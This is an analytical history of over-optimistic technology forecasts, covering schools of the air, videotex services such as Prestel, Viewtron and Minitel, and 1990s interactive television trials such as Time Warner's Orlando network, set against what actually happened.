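Darrow had started the first one in Chicago in 1924, on a station owned by the retailer Sears, Roebuck. He had almost no money, so he got children and their teachers to perform many of the programmes. In 1928 NBC launched the *Music Appreciation Hour*, on which the conductor Walter Damrosch explained orchestral music. By the late 1930s at least 600,000 pupils were listening regularly. NBC's motives were mixed, because educators were pressing the government to reserve channels for education and a respected music series helped the network argue that it could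 be trusted with the airwaves.

Some of the ventures were fragile. Darrow describes one in Oakland, California, that taught subjects from penmanship to thrift. Most of the teachers thought it a great success, but it stopped when its promoter took a job in another city.

The audience figures depend heavily on what the organisers counted. At their peak, the two national networks reached about two million pupils, roughly 7 percent of American schoolchildren. Researchers at Ohio State University concluded in the early 1940s that school broadcasts had never drawn more than a tenth of the pupils who might have listened. *Teachers and Machines* (Cuban, 1986), a history of classroom technology, reports that a six-year study concluded in 1943 that radio had spread rapidly in homes but remained "a stepchild in education".

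Darrow's more detailed figures for Ohio come from the half of the schools listening in the spring of 1930 that returned a report, covering 102,772 pupils. The average pupil listened for 42 minutes a week over 23 weeks, or about 16 hours a year. In a 25-hour school week, 42 minutes is less than 3 percent. These schools had equipment and liked the service enough to report on it. Morgan, who cited Ohio as a success, imagined radio filling 40 percent of the class period in the subjects it was used to teach.

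Wisconsin did much better. Its School of the Air began in 1931 and ran for more than forty years. Teachers signed up for each series and stated how many pupils they had, and in 1959–60 the forms added up to 704,614 registrations. A child who took three courses counted three times, so the organisers divided the registrations by 2.5 to get their published figure of 281,845 pupils, or 56 percent of the state's pupils up to eighth grade. If the average child had really taken four courses, the share would have been 35 percent, still several times the national figure. But teachers sent in the forms to order a manual, so the forms show only an intention to listen, and nobody knows how many of those classes heard the whole series.

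Most of the schools of the air had ended by the 1970s. Suppes and Searle, in *Survey of the Instructional Use of Radio, Television, and Computers*, found that educational stations in the United States broadcast for many hours a week but used relatively little of that time for direct instruction. Portland, Oregon, kept its school of the air going into the mid-1990s, largely by having pupils write and perform the programmes.

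### Why classes did not listen

Many schools had trouble getting a radio or getting it to work. The Ohio schools that explained how they paid for their radios named the board of education 82 times, parent-teacher associations 79 times and school entertainments 74 times. Others had sold paper or magazines. A 1945 New Zealand newspaper report, *Radio in Schools*, found that schools in Otago made little use of the educational broadcasts and that teachers blamed poor reception.

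The timetable was a harder problem, because money didn't solve it. A station broadcast each lesson once, at a fixed time. *The audio-visual handbook* (1942) called it impossible to standardise teaching so that every school could teach the same subject at the same hour, and expressed hope that recordings would help.

Even a broadcast at a convenient hour might have nothing to do with that week's lessons. In 1932 Morgan called this one of the greatest obstacles, since most programmes came from sponsors in distant cities. He proposed giving broadcasting to the state and city authorities that ran the schools. He deserves credit for recognising the problem, but it makes his prediction of success within ten years harder to understand.

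Programmes were also often made with very little money. A college broadcaster in the NAEB Newsletter (1933) warned that professors could not go on adding radio work to a full teaching load and would either rebel or spend less time on preparation. By then, according to Darrow, the number of stations at colleges and universities had fallen to less than half its peak of 105.

### Where radio teaching worked

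There is some evidence that children could learn from radio. In 1930 the University of Wisconsin compared 25 rural schools that received broadcasts with 25 similar schools that did not. Pupils in grades six to eight in the radio schools heard current events lessons three times a week and music lessons twice. In the other schools, teachers spent the same time on the same materials. Darrow reports that the radio lessons were highly successful in music. The current events test favoured the radio schools because the examiners took half of its statements from the broadcasts. The researchers also matched the schools instead of assigning them at random.

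Education by Radio (1931) reprinted a report that 39 of 52 Cleveland teachers approved of teaching arithmetic by radio. Morgan said that Cleveland's radio pupils did better at arithmetic than others and that school physicians had found an improvement in their hearing, but he gave no figures for either claim. A 1942 study found that pupils who listened to Damrosch's programme learned no more than those who had similar music lessons without radio, though the listeners took more interest in classical music.

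Researchers later found much the same for television. Cuban summarises the early comparisons of televised and ordinary lessons as showing no substantial difference in how much pupils learned. That result is disappointing for anyone who expects a revolution, but it means broadcasts can be very useful to a school with nobody to teach the subject.

The strongest evidence that radio can teach comes from poorly supplied schools. In *interactive radio instruction*, the broadcast asks questions and pauses for the class to answer aloud, and the classroom teacher takes over afterwards. A team from Stanford University developed the method in Nicaragua in the 1970s for primary-school mathematics. In a randomised trial, some first-grade classes received the radio lessons, some received textbooks, and the rest carried on as before. The textbook classes finished about a third of a standard deviation ahead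 of the comparison group. The radio classes finished more than a full standard deviation ahead, enough to move an average pupil past about five sixths of that group. Effects of that size are rare in education, and it would be a mistake to expect the same gain in a well-supplied school.

Unlike most school-of-the-air broadcasts, the Nicaraguan lessons were a regular part of the mathematics course, so the teacher did not have to find room for them.

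### Did teachers refuse, or did the machine not fit?

Promoters tended to blame teachers. Darrow wrote that "the smug and the complacent teachers are most often the skeptical ones". Cuban found the same reaction to film, radio, television and computers. In his account, excitement over a new machine leads to studies that lend it scientific credibility, then to disappointment when classes barely use it, and finally to complaints about teachers. People outside the classroom had nearly always chosen the machine, whereas, Cuban points out, nobody would think it right for hospital administrators to order surgeons to use a new instrument.

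His own explanation is that teachers adopt a tool when it helps them do better what they had already decided to do. A teacher has to keep thirty or so children working, cover a syllabus and respond to whatever happens that morning. Teachers can start or stop using a textbook or blackboard at any moment, but a broadcast starts at a fixed time whether or not the class is ready. Teachers also think that their relationship with pupils matters for learning, and they dislike machines that interrupt it.

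In Ohio, between 9,300 and 10,600 pupils listened in each of the first eight grades, but only 3,701 in the tenth and 2,480 in the twelfth. Cuban notes that younger classes have one or two teachers all day, who can rearrange the morning around a programme, while older pupils move among five to seven teachers and face more pressure from outside the school. Part of the drop must have other causes, since fewer teenagers stayed in school in 1930 and much of the material was for younger children.

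Cost is the simplest alternative explanation, and it is probably the right one for schools without a radio. A Wisconsin teacher whose school couldn't afford one used to take his class outside to listen to a conservation programme on his car radio, but few teachers would go that far. Cost explains much less about the schools with radios. One set could serve a whole class, or several classes in an auditorium, yet the Ohio pupils listened for only 42 minutes a week. This was partly because broadcasters offered a limited number of programmes for each grade.

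The low use of computers in schools is poor evidence for Cuban's explanation, because a shortage of machines could account for most of it. Education Week (1993) reported that the share of American schools with computers rose from 18 percent in 1981 to 98 percent in 1991, but that the pupils who used them did so for little more than an hour a week, about 4 percent of teaching time. It also reported that there were 18 pupils for each computer in 1991, and that school computer labs were busy for about four hours a day in 1989. At that rate, each computer would be used for 20 hours a week, or 1.1 hours for each of the 18 pupils. The 98 percent figure hid the shortage because a school with one computer counted the same as a school with fifty. Cuban may well be right about computers for other reasons.

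Poor programmes are harder to separate from poor fit with schools, as Wisconsin's success shows. In 1930 the state had more than 4,000 one-room and small rural schools, and most of their teachers had no training in music or art. The School of the Air offered them singing, drawing and science experiments. Each spring it mailed out the list of books for its reading series, so that teachers could order them from the county library before the next school year. An art teacher, Jim Schwalbach, taught drawing by radio for 34 years. The programmes were good largely because their makers had started from what country teachers lacked. One-room schools also had no bells between lessons, so a teacher could stop for a broadcast without asking anyone.

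Cuban's explanation fits this comparison better than the others do, provided that it is applied to the programme as well as the machine. A forecaster using it in 1932 would have expected heavy use of radio in small rural schools with untrained teachers, and light use in city high schools that already had specialists. That prediction is far less exciting than Morgan's but much closer to what happened.

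People once hoped that earlier machines would let one brilliant teacher reach thousands of children, and they now have the same hope for AI tutors. In 1984 the computer scientist Seymour Papert told a magazine that there would be no schools in the future because the computer would "blow up the school" (quoted in Cuban). By 1997 the most common arrangement for computers in American schools was a separate computer lab. According to Education Week (1997), this was deliberate, because a lab gave pupils access to the machines without changing relations in the ordinary classroom.

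## Videotex: forecast subscribers and actual subscribers

School boards bought radios for teachers to use, but videotex companies hoped to sell directly to families, who would rent or buy the equipment and then pay each time they looked something up. A family could decline to do either, so a revenue forecast had to be right about both how many families would sign up and how much they would use the service.

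Videotex began in Britain, where the Post Office ran the telephone network. Carey and Elton's *When Media Are New* explains that the Post Office expected the number of telephone lines to level off and had counted on a picture telephone to bring in new traffic. When AT&T's Picturephone failed in the United States, the Post Office turned to a plan by one of its engineers, Sam Fedida, to connect homes and businesses to a central store of information. It opened the service, called Prestel, in London in autumn 1979, and more than a dozen countries later ran trials with the same technology. Governments hoped for exports and prestige, while newspaper publishers feared that telephone companies would start selling news. The American press wrote far more about videotex than about the Internet, which eventually replaced it. In 27 newspapers between 1980 and 1992, Carey and Elton found 1,066 articles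 that mentioned videotex and 493 that mentioned the Internet or its two forerunners.

### How a user reached a page and paid for it

A Prestel user had a television set with an adapter and a keypad, connected to the telephone line. The set called a Prestel computer, which sent back an index of subjects. The user pressed a digit to choose a subject, then chose from more detailed menus until a page of information appeared. A page held at most 24 lines of 40 characters. Anyone who knew a page's number could type it in and skip the menus.

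Each Prestel page could lead to no more than ten others. The service had about 130,000 pages at its launch, so reaching the deepest could take five or six choices, and each screen took several seconds to arrive. Outside firms, called "information providers", wrote the pages and set a price for each. The Post Office collected the money and kept a percentage.

The user therefore paid for the equipment (£8 to £10 a month to rent), the telephone call, the time online and many of the pages. Time online in the evening cost 3p for every three minutes. Suppose, for illustration, that a family rents a terminal for £9 a month, goes online for 12 minutes on 20 evenings, and views six pages at 2p each time. The time and the pages come to £2.40 each, so the month costs £13.80 before telephone calls, a total that few families could have worked out in advance.

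Viewtron, the best-known American service, worked much the same way. The newspaper company Knight Ridder ran it, and AT&T supplied a special terminal, the Sceptre, which used the family's television as its screen.

### The forecasts for 1990

Carey and Elton compare six forecasts from the early and mid-1980s of how many American homes would subscribe to videotex in 1990. The median was about 9 million, or nearly one home in ten, and the actual number was about 1 million. The closest forecast was about seven times too high and the worst at least twenty times. All six assumed that videotex would be a success by 1990 or well on the way to it.

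The true figure may have been slightly above 1 million. NTIA (1988), the federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications, reported 720,000 subscribers in 1986 and just over a million in 1987, and the largest service was still adding thousands of customers a month. Carey and Elton say elsewhere that the country had fewer than 2 million online subscribers in 1990. Even if the figure was 2 million, the median forecast was more than four times too high.

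As 1990 approached, the number of homes with the necessary equipment could have revealed the problem. That year about 23 million American homes had a computer, and 15 percent of those computers had a modem, so roughly 3.5 million homes could go online. For a forecast of 9 million subscribers to come true, all of those homes would have had to sign up, and another 5.5 million families would have had to buy or rent a terminal just for videotex.

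Some predictions were far bolder than these six. *Videotex*, a short online history from the mid-1990s, reports predictions at Viewtron's launch in 1983 that 50 million households would have the technology by 1990 and that it would end the printed newspaper. That would have been more than half of all American homes within seven years. DVD players reached that share in six years, but they were cheap by then and let people watch films at home, which they already enjoyed doing.

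Forecasters did much better with a product that had already taken off. Link Resources, the research firm whose forecast for satellite television had missed completely, predicted in 1988 that 25.2 million American homes would own a personal computer in 1990. The actual figure was about 9 percent lower. The forecast covered only two years, and demand for computers was already clear.

Forecasting continued despite poor results. *The Market for Videotex Teletext and Related Services* (1985), a study by Wescom Communications Studies and Research for the Canadian government, conceded that over five years most of these markets had not developed as industry and government expected. Canada had backed its own version of the technology, Telidon. The study reviewed the usual forecasting methods, made new forecasts for every part of the market up to 1989, and used them to estimate software sales and jobs.

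### Who counted as a subscriber

Even the figure of 1 million depends on the wider definition of videotex that North American promoters had come to accept, which included text-only services such as CompuServe. A trade index of online services for January 1988, printed by NTIA, shows how much the definition affected the count.

| What counts as videotex | Subscribers, January 1988 |
|---|---|
| Home services with colour, graphics and page menus, like Viewtron | Close to none |
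| General text services: CompuServe, GEnie, The Source and Delphi | 610,000 |
| The same, plus two electronic mail services, Dialcom and Easylink | 1,035,000 |
| Every online service in the index, including share prices, legal databases and airline reservations | About 2.5 million |

The first row is nearly empty because Viewtron and its main rival had closed in 1986 and Prodigy, the next big attempt, did not open until the summer of 1988. The figures in the other rows are rough because some companies counted passwords and others counted mailboxes or terminals, and one person could be counted several times.

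The industry's association defined videotex as any easy-to-use interactive electronic service, including recorded telephone messages and CD-ROMs. NTIA used a narrower definition in its report, which also quoted an industry association's "vision" that half of all North Americans would use videotex at least occasionally by 2000. Under the broader definition, people who sometimes phoned for a recorded weather forecast were already users.

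### What happened to Prestel, Viewtron and Gateway

British Telecom, which took over the Post Office's telephone business, originally forecast that Prestel would have 50,000 users by September 1982. Prestel had 18,000 by then, 3,000 of them at home. It reached 50,000 in December 1984, more than two years late, and peaked at about 95,000 connected terminals at the end of 1988. Businesses accounted for about 90 percent of use in the early 1980s and 60 percent by the middle of the decade. Small travel agencies, which could book tickets through Prestel, were among the most satisfied customers. British Telecom closed the service to homes in 1991 and sold what remained in 1994. By the end it had around 35,000 subscribers, but only about 2,500 used it regularly.

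Knight Ridder and AT&T tested Viewtron in Coral Gables, a rich suburb of Miami, and concluded that customers would pay up to $600 for a terminal. They launched the service across south Florida in October 1983 with the terminal priced at $900, then cut the price to $600, less than it cost to make. Families could also rent a terminal, with the subscription included, for $39.95 a month. Viewtron grew from about 3,000 users to 20,000 when it opened to the rest of the country and to people with ordinary home computers, but most subscribers left within six months. Knight Ridder had expected to break even in two years. The partners shut the service down in March 1986, after spending more than $50 million.

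The newspaper company Times Mirror opened Gateway in southern California in 1984, also with AT&T. Library Technology Guides gives the opening price, for the first 2,000 subscribers only, as $29.95 a month plus $99 for the decoder. A television good enough to show everything Gateway offered cost another $600 to $800. Gateway closed in the same month as Viewtron.

### Why people did not use it more

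The terminals were the most obvious mistake. A Sceptre could only reach Viewtron, and it tied up the television and the telephone at the same time. In many British homes the telephone was fixed to the wall near the front door, some distance from the television. AT&T and the broadcaster CBS tested computers against single-purpose terminals in Ridgewood, New Jersey, in two rounds of 100 homes each, and the computers did better. Prestel and Viewtron both later wrote software for home computers, though few families owned one at first.

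Charging by the minute also put people off. Companies that sold databases to businesses for $100 an hour assumed that consumers would see $12 an hour in the evenings as a bargain, but consumers showed little interest. Viewtron gained subscribers when it introduced a flat monthly price, but still too few to survive. StarText, a text-only service from a newspaper in Fort Worth, Texas, did better. According to *Videotex*, it charged a flat $5 a month at first and later $9.95, ran on ordinary home computers, and grew by 30 percent a year for its first six years, nearly a fivefold increase. Its low running costs probably helped, because they let it survive while it was small.

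The size of the database, which the promoters advertised, mattered less than they thought. On Prestel, the ten most popular information providers received more than half of all page views. People mainly wanted a small set of things, and in Britain they could get many of them free from *teletext*. Broadcasters sent teletext pages in a repeating cycle, using an unused part of the television signal. A viewer keyed in a page number, and the set displayed that page the next time it was sent. Doubling the number of pages doubled the average wait, so a channel usually carried only one or two hundred, mostly headlines, sports results, weather and television schedules. Carey and Elton think teletext helped videotex a little by making the display equipment cheaper and getting viewers used to reading on a television, but hurt it more by supplying the most popular information.

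Teletext spread through much of Western Europe but failed in North America. Crawford (2025), in a newsletter on the history of technology, describes the pilot at the Utah station KSL, where a new circuit board and remote control nearly doubled the price of a television. KSL gave the modified sets free to its 30 test households, so the trial couldn't show whether anyone would pay for one. Countries outside the United States set a single national standard for teletext, which let manufacturers make the decoders in large numbers. Free teletext can help explain Prestel's troubles in Britain, but not Viewtron's in America, where teletext was nearly absent.

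The designers also misjudged what people wanted to do once they were connected. Prestel's original plan left out communication between users. Early subscribers could send only ready-made messages, such as one announcing that the sender would be late, with a space for the time. Viewtron did not allow private messages at first because Knight Ridder wanted editorial control. When it added electronic mail and chat, they became the most heavily used parts of the service. By one participant's account, news took about 80 percent of Viewtron's budget and produced less than 20 percent of its revenue.

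Electronic mail would not necessarily have rescued Prestel. Even in September 1982, Prestel had only 3,000 home users in a country of more than 50 million people, so hardly any of them would have found a friend to write to. Mail was the largest single use of CompuServe, but CompuServe's subscribers were mostly computer enthusiasts, 94 percent of them male by its own survey, who had plenty to discuss with strangers.

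After the break-up of AT&T, a federal court barred the local Bell telephone companies from selling information services. NTIA argued that this kept these services from ordinary households while France moved ahead. The ban may have slowed adoption, but it can't be the main reason for it being low, because British Telecom ran both the telephone network and Prestel with no such ban and still attracted few homes.

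### Minitel and the free terminal

France removed the most expensive obstacle when its state telephone administration began giving terminals to households in 1983. Households that agreed to do without a paper telephone directory received a small terminal, worth $167, with its own screen and keyboard. The service was officially named Télétel, but people called it Minitel, after the terminal. Users could look up numbers for free and choose from thousands of other services, most of which cost about $10 an hour. The administration added the charges to the ordinary telephone bill and paid the providers their share.

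There were 120,000 terminals at the end of 1983. By early 1990 the administration had given out 5 million, roughly one for every five telephone subscribers. Belgium set up a similar service without free terminals, and the public rarely used it, which is good evidence that the giveaway drove adoption.

Despite those numbers, people used the terminals little. In the early 1990s, according to Carey and Elton, use averaged less than three minutes a day per terminal, and a tenth of the terminals accounted for half of it. The other 90% therefore averaged less than 1 minute 40 seconds. Some of that use was forced, since families that had given up the paper directory needed the terminal to look up telephone numbers. About half of all calls on the network in 1985 went to the directory. Chat was also popular, especially the erotic services, which embarrassed France Télécom when it tried to interest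 schools in the system.

Three minutes a day may not be such a poor result, however. CompuServe's customers used it for about 38 million minutes in June 1987, when it had around 370,000 subscribers, or at most about three and a half minutes a day each. So the average French household, with its free terminal, used videotex almost as much as the average American enthusiast who paid for it. France also had more than ten times as many terminals as CompuServe had subscribers. French use grew over the years, until people began moving to the Internet in the late 1990s.

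It is harder to say whether Minitel paid for itself. The government claimed that savings on printed directories more than covered the cost of the terminals. But according to the figures usually credited to the telephone administration, the terminals cost 8 billion francs over the first eight years, while the directory savings were 500 million francs a year, or 4 billion over the same period. The administration also earned money from calls and reported a profit, but Carey and Elton note that some observers never saw a clear public account of the investment, running costs and revenue. France Télécom switched the service off in 2012.

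Minitel shows that a government can get people to adopt a new medium by paying for the equipment, but the practical question for companies that wanted to copy it in 1988 was whether American families would pay for such a service themselves. One of these companies, U.S. Videotel in Houston, imported 30,000 units based on the French terminal and published a price of $18.59 a month plus ten cents a minute after the first hour. This left out the most important part of the French plan, which was giving households the terminals for free.

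### Scoring a forecast of 40 percent

In June 1982 the Institute for the Future, a California research organisation, published *Teletext and Videotex in the United States*, which the National Science Foundation had commissioned. The New York Times reported the institute's estimate that 40 percent of American households would have two-way videotex by the end of the century.

The forecast was wrong about videotex as a product. By 2000, almost no American home had a television adapter or special terminal for calling up pages from a central videotex computer. Viewtron and Gateway had closed in 1986.

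The forecast was very accurate if read as a prediction of what people could do from home, rather than of the technology they would use. In August 2000 the Census Bureau found that 41.5 percent of American homes had Internet access, which let people read information, send messages, shop and bank. The forecast looked 18 years ahead and was off by 1.5 percentage points.

The institute's own definitions help justify the second test, which might otherwise look like a trick because almost any failed product has some successful relative. Walton (1982), in *Video Merger of Home and School Is Envisioned*, reported that the researchers used "videotex" narrowly for two-way services, but also broadly for "the class of systems which provide electronic information to the home". The Internet fits the broad definition, which was in print eighteen years before anyone scored the forecast.

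The near-perfect match is partly luck. About 26 percent of homes were online in December 1998, and the share was rising by roughly nine percentage points a year. At a steady pace it would have been about 35 percent at the end of 1999 and 45 percent at the end of 2000, and "the end of the century" could mean either date. Either figure would be a respectable result for an 18-year forecast, but less striking than 41.5 percent.

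The same study's teletext estimate was much worse. Walton reported that, by the researchers' best estimate, close to 40 percent of households could be using teletext by the early 1990s. American teletext had disappeared by then, and no other service was sending free pages of text to televisions in 40 percent of homes. This forecast fails both tests, so anyone who praises the institute for its videotex figure should count this one too.

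*The Binding Uncertainty of the Present*, an essay on Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium, asks whether "we have videotex now" and scores the study "KINDA". Kelly points out that in 1982 "two-way" meant a household exchanging messages with a large company. People on the Internet also publish to each other, which he regards as the main event of the 1990s. On this view, the forecasters were right about how many homes would be connected but missed much of what people would do online, the same mistake Knight Ridder made with Viewtron.

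The study's predictions about impact had mixed results. Pew Research Center's *32 years ago, experts foresaw much of today’s digital world* credits the researchers with foreseeing more work at home, electronic banking, personalised news and worries about privacy. It lists electronic referendums and the end of the two-party system among the predictions that failed. The researchers also predicted that some teachers would resist the electronic classroom, a complaint made earlier about school radio.

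### A failed product or an early one

Viewtron's record gives some support to the view that it was simply a bad product. Its subscribers already had the equipment and had been willing to try it, yet most left within six months. A later launch alone would not have made them more interested in reading a newspaper on a television. Philip Meyer, who directed Knight Ridder's news and circulation research, later said the company had thought of the central computer as a printing press and the telephone wires as delivery trucks.

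Carey and Elton lean towards the view that much of the videotex idea was sound but came before there was a market for it. An advertising group at Ogilvy and Mather designed banner advertisements for Viewtron and Gateway a decade before the Web, and Viewtron ran an auction that was surprisingly popular. Prodigy, which IBM and Sears opened in 1988 for people who already had computers, combined a low flat price with advertising and shopping. It reached a few million subscribers but never made a profit. America Online then sold a simple service built around mail and chat, and at its peak had more than 30 million subscribers worldwide.

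These later services offered a different product as well as arriving later, so their success doesn't show whether videotex failed because it was too early. Solving the terminal problem was mostly a matter of waiting for home computers. The later services also put conversation ahead of news, which Knight Ridder could have done in 1983, though it might not have helped with so few subscribers.

The median forecaster expected 9 million American homes to be online in 1990. The number probably reached 9 million around 1995 or 1996, when America Online alone had about 5 million American subscribers. For someone planning a telephone network, who cared only about the number of homes online, the forecast was off by five or six years. The delay mattered more to investors in Viewtron, which by then had been closed for most of a decade.

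## Interactive television: successful demonstrations and the cost of a national service

Viewtron closed after most of its subscribers had left. Some interactive television services kept their customers but closed because their owners couldn't make enough money from them. A forecaster who looked only at how much people liked these services would have expected them to spread.

*Interactive television* has meant something different in almost every decade, so judging a forecast about it requires knowing which meaning applies. *When Media Are New* traces it to 1927, when AT&T sent moving pictures from Washington to New York while people at both ends talked. In the 1950s, American children stuck a plastic sheet to the television screen and drew on it to help a cartoon character, Winky Dink, escape from a tiger. In the 1980s the term often meant playing along with a game show or answering an opinion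 poll. By the early 1990s it meant a package of films on demand, shopping, banking, news and games, which companies planned to deliver over rebuilt cable or telephone networks. When that failed, American companies dropped the name and sold parts of the package as "video on demand" or "program guides". British broadcasters kept the name and used it for voting, betting and extra information.

### Qube

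Warner Amex Cable launched Qube in Columbus, Ohio, at the end of 1977. The remote control had five extra buttons, which viewers used to answer questions on the screen. In an educational programme, for example, viewers could press one button to show that they hadn't understood a point. Participation was strong in some game shows and in a semi-professional football match in which subscribers chose the next play.

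After a few years, about three quarters of the cable households in Columbus subscribed to Qube, but they generally made little use of its interactive programmes, which had much smaller budgets than the network shows they competed with. Each home terminal cost about $200, more than four times as much as an ordinary cable box, and the equipment at the cable company's end cost another $2 million to $3 million.

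Warner Amex also paid for Qube because it was competing with other cable companies for franchises, the rights to wire cities. It promised to build Qube into any system it won, which helped it win Cincinnati, Dallas, Houston and Pittsburgh. Once the big cities had chosen their cable companies, Qube had served much of its purpose, and Warner Amex slowly withdrew it. An outsider who watched Qube spread from city to city could easily have concluded that viewers were demanding it.

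David Lockton, who founded a rival called Interactive Network, blamed Qube's failure on cost rather than lack of interest. *Whatever Happened to the Interactive Media Revolution?* (Botelho, 1989) records him telling a 1989 seminar that two-way cable had cost 40 percent more to lay and maintain. His own system avoided that cost by broadcasting data to a separate terminal. He expected it to be in place nationwide by the end of 1990, with a target market of 6.4 million customers who would pay $300 or more for the device and at least $120 a year. It reached the market in California and Illinois, where it attracted a modest number of enthusiastic subscribers before new partners closed it. Lockton was probably right about Qube's costs, but cheaper cable would not have made the interactive programmes more popular.

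### The Full Service Network in Orlando

In January 1993 Time Warner announced the most ambitious of the 1990s systems, the Full Service Network, for the suburbs of Orlando, Florida. The company planned to open it in April 1994 but had to build almost every part from scratch, and held the launch in a hotel ballroom on 14 December 1994. According to Next TV's *Orlando Revisited*, the chief executive, Gerald Levin, and a colleague ordered two films and paused both, bought two Bugs Bunny caps from an on-screen shop, and played gin rummy with a family across town. The engineers had a recorded demonstration ready in case the network crashed, but they didn't need it.

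The launch was good evidence that the technology worked, but not that Time Warner could install it quickly. *Interactive Television* (Flower, 1995) counted seven connected homes in January 1995. *Deconstructing Interactive TV Networks* (Kim, 1999) reported 62 in June, and the network did not reach its planned 4,000 until around the middle of 1996. Each home needed a terminal that combined a cable converter with a powerful graphics computer and cost about $4,500.

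Customers used the service. Films on demand were the clear favourite, and by some reports postage stamps were the most popular purchase. About 10 percent of homes paid an extra $1.95 or $3.95 a month for access to roughly 100 newscasts, clips and full-length news programmes. But these small fees had to support a staff of producers and reporters, and Time Warner cut back on original material before the trial ended.

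Time Warner announced in April 1997 that it would close the network. Time magazine, which the company owned, suggested that it might have been "the most expensive pizza-delivery system ever invented". Anonymous sources quoted in the press put the total cost at $300 million to $500 million, or $75,000 to $125,000 for each home. Those figures are a poor guide to the cost of a national service, because 4,000 terminals at $4,500 each come to only $18 million. Time Warner presumably spent most of the rest on developing technology that it could have used again in other cities.

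### The telephone companies' trials

Telephone companies wanted to sell television over their own lines, partly because cable companies were preparing to sell telephone service. Between 1994 and 1996 they announced more than 30 major tests of interactive television. According to Carey and Elton, the companies cut back or cancelled all of them.

In 1992 Bell Atlantic, which served the mid-Atlantic states, planned to start a commercial service in 1994, but it started only a small one, in Virginia, in 1995. In Dover Township, New Jersey, it promised 384 digital channels and many interactive functions but ran an ordinary cable system instead. GTE's Main Street, a simpler service of still pictures and sound, was available to half a million homes in New England. Software companies also took part. *The Microsoft Interactive TV System* (Jones, 1997) describes two small trials of Microsoft's system.

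| Trial | Homes reached | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T, Chicago | 50, all employees' | Ran for ten months in 1992–93 |
| GTE Main Street, New England | About 4,000 customers by early 1995 | Still losing money in 1995 |
| Time Warner, Orlando | 4,000 by mid-1996 | Closed in 1997 |
| Bell Atlantic, Fairfax County, Virginia | 1,000 | Faded out around 1997 |
| Bell Atlantic, Dover Township, New Jersey | 400 in 1996 | Became ordinary cable television |
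| Microsoft, Redmond, Washington | 100 | Ended in early 1997 |
| Microsoft with NTT and NEC, Yokosuka, Japan | 298 | Ended in April 1997 |

GTE had planned Main Street around focus groups in which affluent suburban families asked above all for an interactive shopping centre that would save them time. "But we created the service based on that, and no one watched it," Jerry Barlow of GTE recalled in a 1995 *Wired* article quoted by Elon University. The company then promoted games and quizzes instead.

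Surveys also disagreed about films. Flower reports that 600 Americans in one magazine survey ranked films tenth among 26 uses of the "information highway". In a much larger survey paid for by broadcasters, 30 percent were interested in films on demand, and no other service interested more than 12 percent. The trials supported the larger survey. Households in a Denver trial run by the cable company TCI and its partners, and in a similar Bell Atlantic trial in Virginia, bought 2.5 to 3.3 films a month, compared with a national average of 0.26 for homes with pay-per-view.

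### Why a popular service could lose money

In 1995 Forrester Research estimated that a service like Orlando's would cost at least $1,700 per home and take 10 to 15 years to pay back, according to a *Wired* column kept by Elon University. That implies a profit of about $9.50 to $14 a month from each home, before interest.

Films alone were unlikely to earn that much. GTE found that people would pay only about $1 more for a film on demand than for one from a shop. Suppose a household buys three films a month at $4 each and the company keeps half. The company earns $6 a month, so it needs more than 23 years to recover $1,700, and longer if the household buys fewer films once the novelty wears off. Some households in the trials also cancelled channels such as HBO to pay for films, which would reduce the company's gain. Companies hoped that shopping and advertising would make up the difference.

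Florida Trend's *Business Beat* reports that Forrester estimated the cost at about $1,200 per household in late 1994 and that other estimates were as high as $2,000. Lightwave's *Time Warner delivers full-service video network* breaks down a lower estimate into $200 to $250 for fibre and $750 for the boxes, servers, switches and software. A cable company could also use the fibre for telephone calls and Internet access, but it would have to recover most of the $750 from interactive television.

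Time Warner was betting that this equipment would become cheap. Tom Feige, who ran the Orlando network, correctly predicted in 1995 that boxes would sell for less than $500 within two years. Higham, in *Public's appetite for digital TV gives taste of interactive future*, reports that after two years in Orlando the company ordered a million digital boxes at about $400 each, for a simpler system. Feige also planned to supply the Full Service Network to 85 percent of Time Warner's 9 million subscribers by 1998, but cheaper boxes didn't solve its other problems, and by then it had closed.

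Videoway, a service in Montreal and Quebec City, is a clearer case of a popular product that its owner gave up. Subscribers paid nothing for the equipment and less than $10 a month. More than 230,000 households joined, over a fifth of the cable homes in those markets, and they used it an average of 13 hours a week. They played games, chose camera angles in sports matches, and picked the difficulty of exercise programmes. Videoway did this by using four cable channels at once and switching viewers between them. The cable company could sell those four channels separately, and in 1996 it cut the service to one channel and removed the interactive video.

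### The forecasts and their critics

Companies and consultants published several forecasts with dates and numbers.

| Forecast | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| TCI: some video on demand for nearly all of its 10 million subscribers by 1996 | 1993 | No national service |
| SRI International: no more than 2 million American subscribers to video on demand by 1997 | 1993 | Correct: only small trials |
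| Time Warner: network in 85 percent of its 9 million homes by 1998 | 1995 | Closed at about 4,000 homes |
| GTE: interactive television in up to 60 percent of American homes by 2003 | 1995 | Too high unless the Web counts |
| Frost & Sullivan: $12.87 billion a year in services and advertising by the end of 2002 | 1996 | Too high unless the Web counts |

SRI International, formerly the Stanford Research Institute, made the most accurate forecast. The Los Angeles Times' *Interactive TV?* (1993) reports that SRI used data on the existing habits and attitudes of 20,000 households, plus 1,500 households likely to try new things early. SRI concluded that no interactive service except advanced games would reach 10 percent of homes within five years. Media companies had paid for this research, and TCI's spokesman replied that people who had usually been right were betting "many billions" on the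 opposite view. According to Flower, the *Wall Street Journal* called the report a "freak show".

SRI deserves a little less credit than the table suggests. Its forecast of "no more than 2 million" would have been correct even if the number had been zero, and the trials reached only a few thousand homes. Anyone who relied on that forecast to plan for 1 million would also have lost a lot of money.

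Frost & Sullivan's *Interactive Television Services and Advertising Expected to Become a $12 Billion-a-Year Industry* (1996) started its forecast from 1995 revenue of $554.8 million, but most of that presumably came from ordinary pay-per-view rather than an established interactive market. More than $545 million came from on-demand services, in a year when hardly anyone had true video on demand, and interactive advertising had no measurable revenue. Reaching the forecast total would have taken growth of about 57 percent a year for seven years. A later Strategis Group forecast, printed in ClickZ's *Interactive TV Market Remains Complex*, assumed very fast growth and still put only 11.6 million homes on interactive television in 2002. Each home would have had to bring in about $1,100 that year to reach Frost & Sullivan's total.

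The journalist Evan Schwartz toured the trials for *Wired* in 1995 and argued that people had always used television to waste time, whereas they used computers to save it. He also complained, in a passage quoted by Elon University, that the companies' networks, unlike the Internet, were not open to viewers who wanted to make and distribute their own programmes. Both points have held up fairly well. Most interactive shopping moved to the Web, and YouTube, where anyone can upload videos, now accounts for a larger share of American television viewing than Netflix.

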